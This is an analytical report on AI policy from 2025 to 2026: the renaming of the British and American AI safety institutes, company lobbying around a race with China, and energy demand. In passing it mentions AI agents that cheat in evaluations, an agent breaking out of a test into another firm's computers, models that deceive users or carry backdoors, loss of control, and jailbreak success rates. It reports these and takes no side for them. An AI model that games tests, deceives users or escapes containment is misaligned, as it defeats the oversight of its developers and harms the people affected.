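After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. But India held the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit, again without "safety" in the title. Pichai's message in his speech, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026), had hardly changed since Paris. According to India Currents, he promoted a $15 billion Google investment in India, including a large computing hub in the coastal city of Visakhapatnam, and called AI the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes. In Paris he had called it "the most profound shift of our lifetimes".

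## From AI safety to AI security: the renamed institutes

On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On June 3, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both offices test the most capable models, often before release, but cannot block them. They depend on companies for early access, so the dangers they look for are the ones company leaders have most reason to discuss with governments.

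### What the two words mean

AI safety covers harm from accidents and from systems that pursue the wrong goals, while AI security covers harm from attackers and adversaries. A rough test is whether a person or government intends the harm.

If a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, that is both a security problem and a safety problem. It is a security problem because the terrorist intends the harm and the model does what its user wants. But in 2023 it also counted as safety. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government listed two main risks under "frontier AI safety": misuse by bad actors, then loss of control. Much of the remedy is also training the model to refuse, which is usually a safety team's job.

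The theft of model weights is the clearest example of a security problem, because a hacker can copy the file no matter how well the model behaves. But the thief can then train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so poor security can undo good safety work.

An AI agent that acts outside its task is a safety problem if nobody told it to. If an agent breaks out of a test and into another firm's computers, the fault lies in how its developer trained or contained it, but the other firm will still see an intrusion and call its security staff. If the agent was following instructions that an outsider planted on a web page, the incident also involves an attack.

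The distinction between safety and security therefore separates the causes of harm but does not neatly divide the work. The case of the straying agent matters most for judging the renamings, because a security office could stop working on it and still claim to be doing its job.

### The British renaming

Security was part of the British institute's job from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope". The institute planned to test four things: abilities that would help an attacker, effects on society such as biased outputs, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists two earlier names for the institute, the Foundation Model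 Taskforce and the Frontier AI Taskforce.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory. It also dropped a subject, as the government said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that his department would deal with those matters through other programs, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge.

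Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". This slightly oversimplifies the history, since effects on society, including bias, had been one of the four subjects in 2023.

The press release did not mention loss of control, but Kyle discussed it in his speech the same day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". Losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic", he said, and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days later, his letter cited the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models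 themselves". These are safety concerns by any strict definition, and they are close to what the doomsayers were saying.

### The American renaming

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, went further than Kyle. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but that CAISI would make sure their systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) fairly called this language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School.

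The statement gave CAISI six tasks. Some were familiar: developing guidelines and voluntary standards, making voluntary testing agreements with companies, and coordinating with other agencies. Its tests for national-security risks would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also assess adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last task is odd for a testing laboratory and comes directly from the competitiveness framing. JD Vance had made the same complaint about regulation when he spoke in Paris.

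The list omits loss of control. The words "such as" allow for unlisted risks, but "demonstrable" makes this one harder to include, because people worry more about losing control of future systems than present ones. The statement directs CAISI to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Under its general duty to evaluate US systems, CAISI could still examine an American model that deceived its users.

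| Subject | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included in Kyle's speech | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Test models "wherever they come from" | Assess adversaries' models |
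| Rules across borders | Lay foundations for international governance | Not mentioned | Guard against burdensome foreign rules |

The institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name included it and that a draft press release left the institute's duties largely unchanged. But officials were already removing the word elsewhere. According to a reposted article, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sent its research partners a new agreement in March 2025 that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. NIST also asked them in the agreement to prioritize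 "reducing ideological bias".

Some supporters of the institute were still relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

### Does "securitization" fit?

In international relations, securitization means successfully presenting an issue as a threat to survival that calls for measures ordinary politics would not accept. The idea comes from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their theory, no issue is a security matter by nature. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) applies this theory to AI policy.

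By that definition, the 2023 extinction statement is a better example than either renaming. It named a threat to human survival, and in the same month Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could put a company out of business. When governments started using the word "security", they asked for less than Altman had. The renamed institutes gained no such powers, Kyle promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and Lutnick promised less regulation.

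Securitization also tends to move a subject out of public debate, and this part of the concept fits the institutes better. Kyle said that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on foreign and domestic models but would share them with allies. The US government later restricted what CAISI could publish.

Guo and Zhang give another reason not to infer too much from the vocabulary. They measured which words tended to occur within 15 words of each other in official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts and to "health" in the European ones. Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the British renaming would be hard to express in Chinese. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was most closely linked to "stability". Because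 the study pools three years of documents, it cannot show whether the American meaning shifted in 2025.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, make a harsher argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later devised ways of deciding how much risk from nuclear power a society should accept. Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but he thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and leave the choice of limit to others. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now make that choice themselves, and that they use both an arms race with China and "speculative 'existential' risks" to justify weak standards for military AI. These justifications, they argue, hide the ordinary unreliability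 of such systems, which could kill soldiers or civilians and give an enemy something to exploit.

The critics are right about who decides, as the Seoul commitments showed. Their remedy is harder to apply, because engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model will help someone release a pathogen. Their criticism also applies equally to the language of 2023 and 2025, so it doesn't support simply restoring the old name.

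Describing AI research as security work can protect it as well as hide problems. A minister who wanted growth and disliked doomsayers could keep funding research on loss of control once it was treated as a national security issue. That was probably worth the change of name, though not for people who had wanted the institute to measure discrimination.

### The same words in the companies

Companies did not follow the governments in any orderly way. OpenAI moved early, in May 2024, when it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and its board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic kept the word "safety" for protections that were mostly against attackers. Its policy graded them by "AI Safety Level". When it first applied the third level to a model, in May 2025, the measures all counted as security by the definitions above, because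 they were meant to stop people from stealing the weights and from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The companies' agreements with the American institute show the change more clearly. The ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 officially covered AI safety research, testing and evaluation. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models before release so that its scientists could check them for vulnerability to cyberattack, military misuse and "national-security flaws". The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* describes the checks this way and reports that the department soon took the page down.

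Amodei supplied a quotation for the British press release in February 2025 because Anthropic had agreed that day to explore uses of Claude in public services. He said the company would keep working with the institute "to ensure secure deployment". The word "secure" is weak evidence of a change in his views, because people quoted in a government's press release tend to borrow its words. That same week, he also warned in his statement on the Paris summit that people might lose control of AI.

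### What the institutes went on testing

In Britain most of the work continued. Kyle reported in Munich that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested, and that models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. Under its new name, the AI Security Institute lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, along with cyber misuse and safeguards. Alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is safety in the narrowest sense. The institute also studies human influence and societal resilience, so some of the 2023 work on society continued too. In July 2026 the government abolished the technology department and moved dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The UK government's *AI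 Security Institute* page now describes the mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and uses the word "security" only in the institute's name.

The American institute was already doing security work before it was renamed. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, largely on biology, hacking and software. The American institute had also set up a task force with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for national-security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that the task force was still growing under CAISI in May 2026.

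The bigger change was in whose models the public could read about. NIST announced that CAISI had evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI later evaluated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A preliminary evaluation by CAISI and the British institute found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, also Chinese, did "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", according to a letter in which the California Democrat Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about the state of CAISI (Khanna, 2026). These evaluations are what one would expect from Lutnick's mandate. But CAISI also published a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Such cheating is behavior the testers did not intend and involves no attacker, so some safety work continued, though it was no longer called that.

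In June 2026, a year after the renaming, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the matter with two White House officials that month, according to a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026). By November the center had no permanent director and was informally reporting to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

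By then CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On September 29, 2026, Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word the ones Lutnick gave the center in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

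## The argument for winning the race in company submissions to the White House

In March 2025, three months before the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, three leading developers told the White House what they wanted from the government. Anthropic (2025) wrote on March 6 and OpenAI (2025) on March 13. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is also dated March 13. All three companies welcomed the goal of American leadership in AI. OpenAI and Google argued that staying ahead required protection from state AI laws, while Anthropic made no request about state laws and asked the government to let fewer chips reach China.

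### Trump's orders and the request for comments

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order also called for an AI Action Plan, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes the White House's complaint that Biden's "onerous" requirements would "threaten American technological leadership".

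The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on February 6. Companies, think tanks, news publishers and civil society groups replied by the March 15 deadline, according to Just Security. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments in April.

The companies borrowed some of their language from the administration. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the replies, describes the plan as a list of actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so a company that wrote about dominance was partly repeating the government's wording. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's order. OpenAI and Google both quoted JD Vance's speech in Paris, and Google repeated his line about catching "lightning in a bottle" in a blog post. The specific requests are better evidence of what each company wanted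 than this borrowed language.

### DeepSeek

On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems before answering and whose weights anyone can download. Abiri reports that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost about $6 million to train on export-restricted chips, compared with roughly $100 million for US competitors. He adds that the full development cost was probably much higher.

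Americans drew different lessons from R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on January 27 that it showed Trump was right to rescind Biden's order, which Sacks said had "hamstrung American AI companies". The same week, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip controls now mattered more. In March, OpenAI rated R1 "at best on par with several US models" but said it showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Altman sounded less worried when Ted Cruz asked him about DeepSeek two months later.

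Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. The company also said that R1 did not have abilities that directly mattered for national security. Anthropic used the test result to argue that the government should be able to test any new model quickly, foreign or American. Sacks, Amodei and OpenAI each used R1's release to support a policy they already favored, so DeepSeek's success cannot alone explain their positions, though it did make the claim that China was close behind much easier to believe.

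### What the companies asked for

Some of the requests concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips those outside the top tier could buy.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A "global AI competition"; Chinese holders of US patents | America should stay "dominant over China and our other adversaries" |
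| Chip exports | Keep the three tiers but move more countries into the top one; keep China out | Ease rules that burden US cloud companies; enforce controls better | Restrict more chips and close smuggling routes |
| State AI laws | Override those on frontier model security for companies that cooperate | Override those on frontier models | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works | Protect training on copyrighted works that are publicly available | No request |
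| Energy | Faster permits, more power lines, special economic zones | Faster permits, more power lines | Faster permits, 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
| Testing | Voluntary, through one federal office | Standards and protocols developed with industry | More federal testing, and a legal duty to test if evidence shows critical risks |
| Gravest risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same weapons, as a research subject | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, control of "highly agentic models" |

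OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about the abilities and risks of their models. In return, the government would shield them from state laws on the security of frontier models, like the one proposed in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills proposed so far in 2025 and said that complying with such laws could weaken the economy and national security. Its proposal for voluntary cooperation differed from Altman's position in 2023, when he asked the Senate for a compulsory license.

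OpenAI also used China to support its position on copyright. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, "the race for AI is effectively over". That is an exaggeration, because losing the doctrine would raise costs but companies could still pay for licenses, and data is only one of the things a model needs. OpenAI was also defending itself against copyright suits at the time.

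Google complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It also cited the race in arguing to keep a procedure for challenging patents that the government had granted by mistake, because foreign holders could use such patents to "block and bottleneck American AI innovation". The procedure may well deserve support, but any large technology company would want it even if China had no AI industry. Google also asked for balanced controls on chips. Strict controls would cost its cloud business sales.

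Anthropic expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners across most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China. The diffusion rule let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also asked Washington to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic had little to lose from these requests, because it does not sell chips and strict controls hold back some of its competitors.

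Abiri counts Anthropic among the companies that cite national security to resist regulation. He quotes its proposal to "identify and eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but leaves out the next words, "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to buy and use AI faster, which does not require changing the rules for developers.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned extinction. Anthropic came closest to mentioning the loss of control of AI when it suggested a study of the security needed to control models that act largely on their own. A commenter on a copy of Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong wished the company had said that "bad things could still happen by accident". Amodei had said something close to that a few weeks earlier in his statement on the Paris summit, where he also asked governments to enforce transparency. In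 the submission, his company asked the government only to find ways to "encourage" transparency. The company had probably softened its message for the new administration.

### What the July 2025 plan adopted

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. All three companies had asked for faster permits for power and data centers and for wider use of AI in government, and the plan included both. It also promoted exports of American AI, as OpenAI and Google had wanted. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, and it praised the sections on safety testing and security coordination. In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was pleased the administration recognized that the US lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy".

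By then OpenAI had received something close to the federal office it had proposed. In March it had suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute to compare American models with those of adversaries and look for back doors in foreign models. Howard Lutnick gave the renamed institute both tasks in June. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the institute, and its testing work continued.

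Other requests failed or succeeded only in part. Only Congress can override state laws, as OpenAI had noted in its submission, so the plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. It made no recommendation on copyright. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. The government had restricted the H20 in April 2025, as Anthropic had asked, but in July, days before the plan appeared, it agreed to let sales resume.

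None of this proves that the companies wrote the policy. Anthropic had praised Trump in March for making energy a priority from his first day, so on energy the companies may have asked for what the administration already wanted.

### The race argument in full

The race argument against regulation depends on four claims:

1. China is racing toward the same goal.
2. The country that gets there first will have a decisive and lasting advantage.
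3. Rules on AI developers would cost the United States its lead.
4. The world is safer if the United States is ahead.

Parts of the argument predate the 2024 shift. Abiri cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, where he planned to say that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". Abiri also quotes Amodei telling the Senate in July 2023 that a pause in American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

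Amodei has since developed the argument furthest. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, limit its adversaries' access and share the benefits with countries that join. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. It also quotes his DeepSeek essay, where he wrote that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

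The fullest version of this argument is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes China's access to American chips in foreign data centers, and prevents Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. This leaves American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them widely in its economy and armed forces and sells cheap AI systems around the world.

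None of these three works concludes that the United States should drop its safety rules. Amodei and Anthropic argue that China is competing, that a lead matters and that democracies should hold it, so the United States should deny China chips. OpenAI and Google added the claim that rules would make the United States lose the race. A leader can therefore believe most of the race argument and still want regulation.

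### China's goals

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who criticized the Paris summit, denies that the race American companies describe exists. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* he concludes that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him and largely agree. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and at least in public China does not behave as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats while profiting from the response. They also argue that a government determined to win such a race would be unlikely to let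 Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, as Washington has done under certain conditions.

China could still be a dangerous competitor without having that goal. Anthropic accepts that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describes a continuing contest instead. It cites tens of billions of dollars of Chinese state investment, the use of AI for surveillance in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. The head of at least one Chinese company, Alibaba, has gone further and called AGI the company's primary objective.

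This evidence shows that China wants to be a leading AI power and to use AI for military purposes and repression, but not that its government is running a program to build superintelligence before the United States does. OpenAI blurred this difference when it wrote, in a single sentence, that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Communist Party wanted to overtake them by 2030. China's target for 2030 is to lead in AI generally. Ó hÉigeartaigh is persuasive about superintelligence, but his argument does little to ease fears of Chinese cyberattacks or surveillance.

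The distinction matters for policy because talk of a race could push China into one, as Rendall and colleagues warn. An ordinary technological rival may have no reason to risk building unsafe superintelligence until it believes that the United States is about to build it first.

### How long a lead would last

Amadori and colleagues explain how a small lead could become permanent. AI systems first learn to do most AI research themselves, so progress no longer depends on the number and talent of human researchers. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, and the gap grows. Finally, the leader uses them to design weapons and defenses that can disarm its rivals, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones, using few resources.

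Evidence up to 2025, however, suggests that a lead in AI is hard to keep. Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri concludes that knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last, because the cost of computing falls, companies release their models openly and researchers change jobs.

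The test scores probably exaggerate the convergence, since two good models will both approach full marks on an old test. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have kept up only by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. It argues that if the United States stopped all three, its advantage in computing would grow, partly because AI systems now speed up AI research. Anthropic cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

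This explanation is hard to disprove, because Anthropic can treat a wide gap as proof that export controls work and a narrow one as proof that they leak. The company also benefits commercially when the government protects its models from copying. But some of its evidence comes from outside the company. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, and Chinese executives have said they lack chips.

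Even if Anthropic is right about the past, the lead it hopes for may not be decisive. In its good scenario, China has the equivalent of America's 2028 models by 2029 or 2030. A lag of one or two years is long in this industry, but it is far from an "eternal 1991". The larger claim depends on AI research becoming automated enough to keep widening the gap, which nobody can test from past scores. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, calls such a change "plausible" at some point.

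### What rules would cost

OpenAI's best argument about state laws is that states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. A rule that binds only one side can hurt that side, but the argument doesn't establish how much.

Abiri argues that good rules often burden companies little and can even help them. In Britain, a program that let financial companies test new products under supervision cut their authorization time by 40%, and companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. China also regulates its AI developers. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for AI services offered to the public, which held up a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu for about six months.

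These comparisons are weaker than Abiri suggests. Investors may have preferred the British companies because the regulator had admitted promising ones. Even a faster review delays a release, and frontier developers release new models every few months, so waiting 9.9 months for each approval would be a serious burden. Abiri accepts that bad rules can do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

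He is right, however, that the delay depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes much less time than waiting for a license. OpenAI and Google did not estimate how many months any particular state law would delay them, although their argument depends on it.

Anthropic's account of distillation also weakens the case against rules, though the company does not say so. If Chinese developers stay close by copying American models, delaying an American release also delays the copy. If a rule slowed releases, the United States would lose some sales and useful products, but less of its lead than the race argument implies. It could lose more if a rule slowed research inside the companies.

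### Whether an American lead is safer

Anthropic gives two main reasons why the world would be safer with democracies ahead. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit on their power. A close race would also make companies release models too early and make governments afraid to regulate them. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one test by the US government's AI testing center, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

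In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described how a lead might help with safety. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could give up part of its advantage and use the time to make its systems safe. This is a serious answer to the charge that racing and caution are incompatible, because slowing down is less frightening for a country that is a year ahead than for one that is a week ahead.

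Rendall and colleagues reply that the race creates three dangers before anyone can benefit from such a lead. The United States might lose. China might attack first because it fears permanent defeat, perhaps after a crisis over Taiwan. Or people might lose control of the winning system, in which case it would not matter which country built it. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. In 2026 Trump was still declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home.

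They concede that their proposed international limit on superintelligence might be impossible to verify, and that better algorithms would eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. If so, an American slowdown might let someone less careful take the lead. But their more modest proposals do not require the United States to give up its lead. It could share the results of safety research, as it once shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the United States is far ahead.

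Abiri argues more broadly that deregulation harms national security even if the United States wins the race. In the near term, he expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. After that, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually companies might rush to deploy AGI they cannot control. Countries would drop their safeguards for fear of one another, and all of them would be less safe.

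American rules do not bind a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights, so a terrorist whom Claude refuses to help could turn to a model with weaker safeguards. But this does not undermine every rule that Abiri wants to keep. If companies that make DNA to order have to screen their customers' requests, they can stop a dangerous order whichever model helped to write it. Tests of American models offer less protection against foreign ones, but they are still the most direct way to find out whether an American model is likely to escape its makers' control.

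Believers in the race and believers in extinction disagree mainly about that last danger. According to Amadori and colleagues, both groups expect very powerful AI soon, but believers in the race assume that whoever builds it can control it. A company leader could therefore move from warning of extinction to arguing for the race by becoming more confident about control, without changing any other forecast. The 2025 submissions show little sign of such confidence. OpenAI and Google did not argue that the control problem was nearly solved, and Anthropic asked the government to study it.

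In September 2026 Amodei proposed to use the American lead in roughly the way Aschenbrenner had suggested, by slowing down only as much as the lead allowed. Four months earlier, his company had estimated that lead to be "at least several months".

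## Energy and data centers as a contest with China

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disagreed about much in their March 2025 submissions, but all three asked for faster permits for power plants and data centers. They had an ordinary business reason, since AI chips take a great deal of electricity to run and cool, and a company that cannot get that electricity cannot sell what the chips would produce. Between November 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic presented this need as a national one. They argued that more power lets a country run more chips, that more chips let it lead in AI, and that China was adding power plants much faster than the United States.

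### From a shortage of power to an "existential challenge"

OpenAI published an infrastructure blueprint on November 13, 2024, eight days after Trump won the election. OpenAI (2024) wrote, "Energy above all is critical to the US maintaining its lead." The company also applied Altman's line about "no third option" to investment, saying that an estimated $175 billion in global funds waiting to be invested would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. OpenAI needed investors and stood to benefit from this framing. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, told CNBC that the American AI industry would need about 50 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, roughly the output of 50 nuclear reactors, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*.

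On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Its first funders were OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX. Goldman (2025) reported that Altman called it the "most important project of this era". OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) promised a "strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". It did not ask the government for anything or give a figure in gigawatts. OpenAI later described the plan as a commitment to 10 GW, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt.

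In July, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) called domestic data centers "a national security and economic imperative". The company expected to need a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It also expected the whole American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. In March it had given 2027 as the date for 50 GW, and Lehane had said 2030. Anthropic complained that American permits took years while typical Chinese construction permits took three to six months, though it said the United States should not copy China's methods. In a companion post, it also argued that without enough power at home, American developers might have to move abroad and expose sensitive technology to adversaries.

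OpenAI used the strongest language. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) said the United States had to build big, "as it has always done when facing an existential challenge". In 2023 "existential" had referred to the risk that AI might kill everyone, but here it described American industry's inability to build fast enough. A month later OpenAI told the White House science office that the country could not keep its advantage while an "electron gap" with China persisted. Its public post *Seizing the AI opportunity* called electrons "the new oil".

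| Document | Power | Money | Requests to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, November 2024 | About 50 GW for US AI by 2030 (Lehane) | $175 billion to attract from global funds | Economic zones with quick permits; a national program for power lines; "government backstops", such as promises to buy a project's electricity |
| Stargate, January 2025 | 10 GW, by OpenAI's later account | $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it at once | None in the announcement |
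| Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, July 2025 | At least 50 GW for US AI by 2028 | $50 billion for its own data centers, announced that November | Leases on federal land; faster environmental reviews; loans and guarantees for makers of grid parts and turbines |
| OpenAI's letter, October 2025 | 100 GW of new US capacity every year | Over $400 billion of Stargate investment in three years | A chip-factory tax credit extended to data centers; loans and guarantees for suppliers; faster permits; a reserve of copper and other materials |

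Anthropic (2025) planned to build $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York, so it too stood to gain from the faster permits it had asked for in July.

### What 429 gigawatts would power

OpenAI's main evidence for the electron gap was that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which OpenAI described as "roughly enough to power a small American city." Capacity is the power a plant can produce at full output. The energy it delivers over time, usually counted in kilowatt-hours, also depends on how many hours it runs. A 1 GW solar farm delivers far less energy in a year than a 1 GW nuclear plant because it produces nothing at night.

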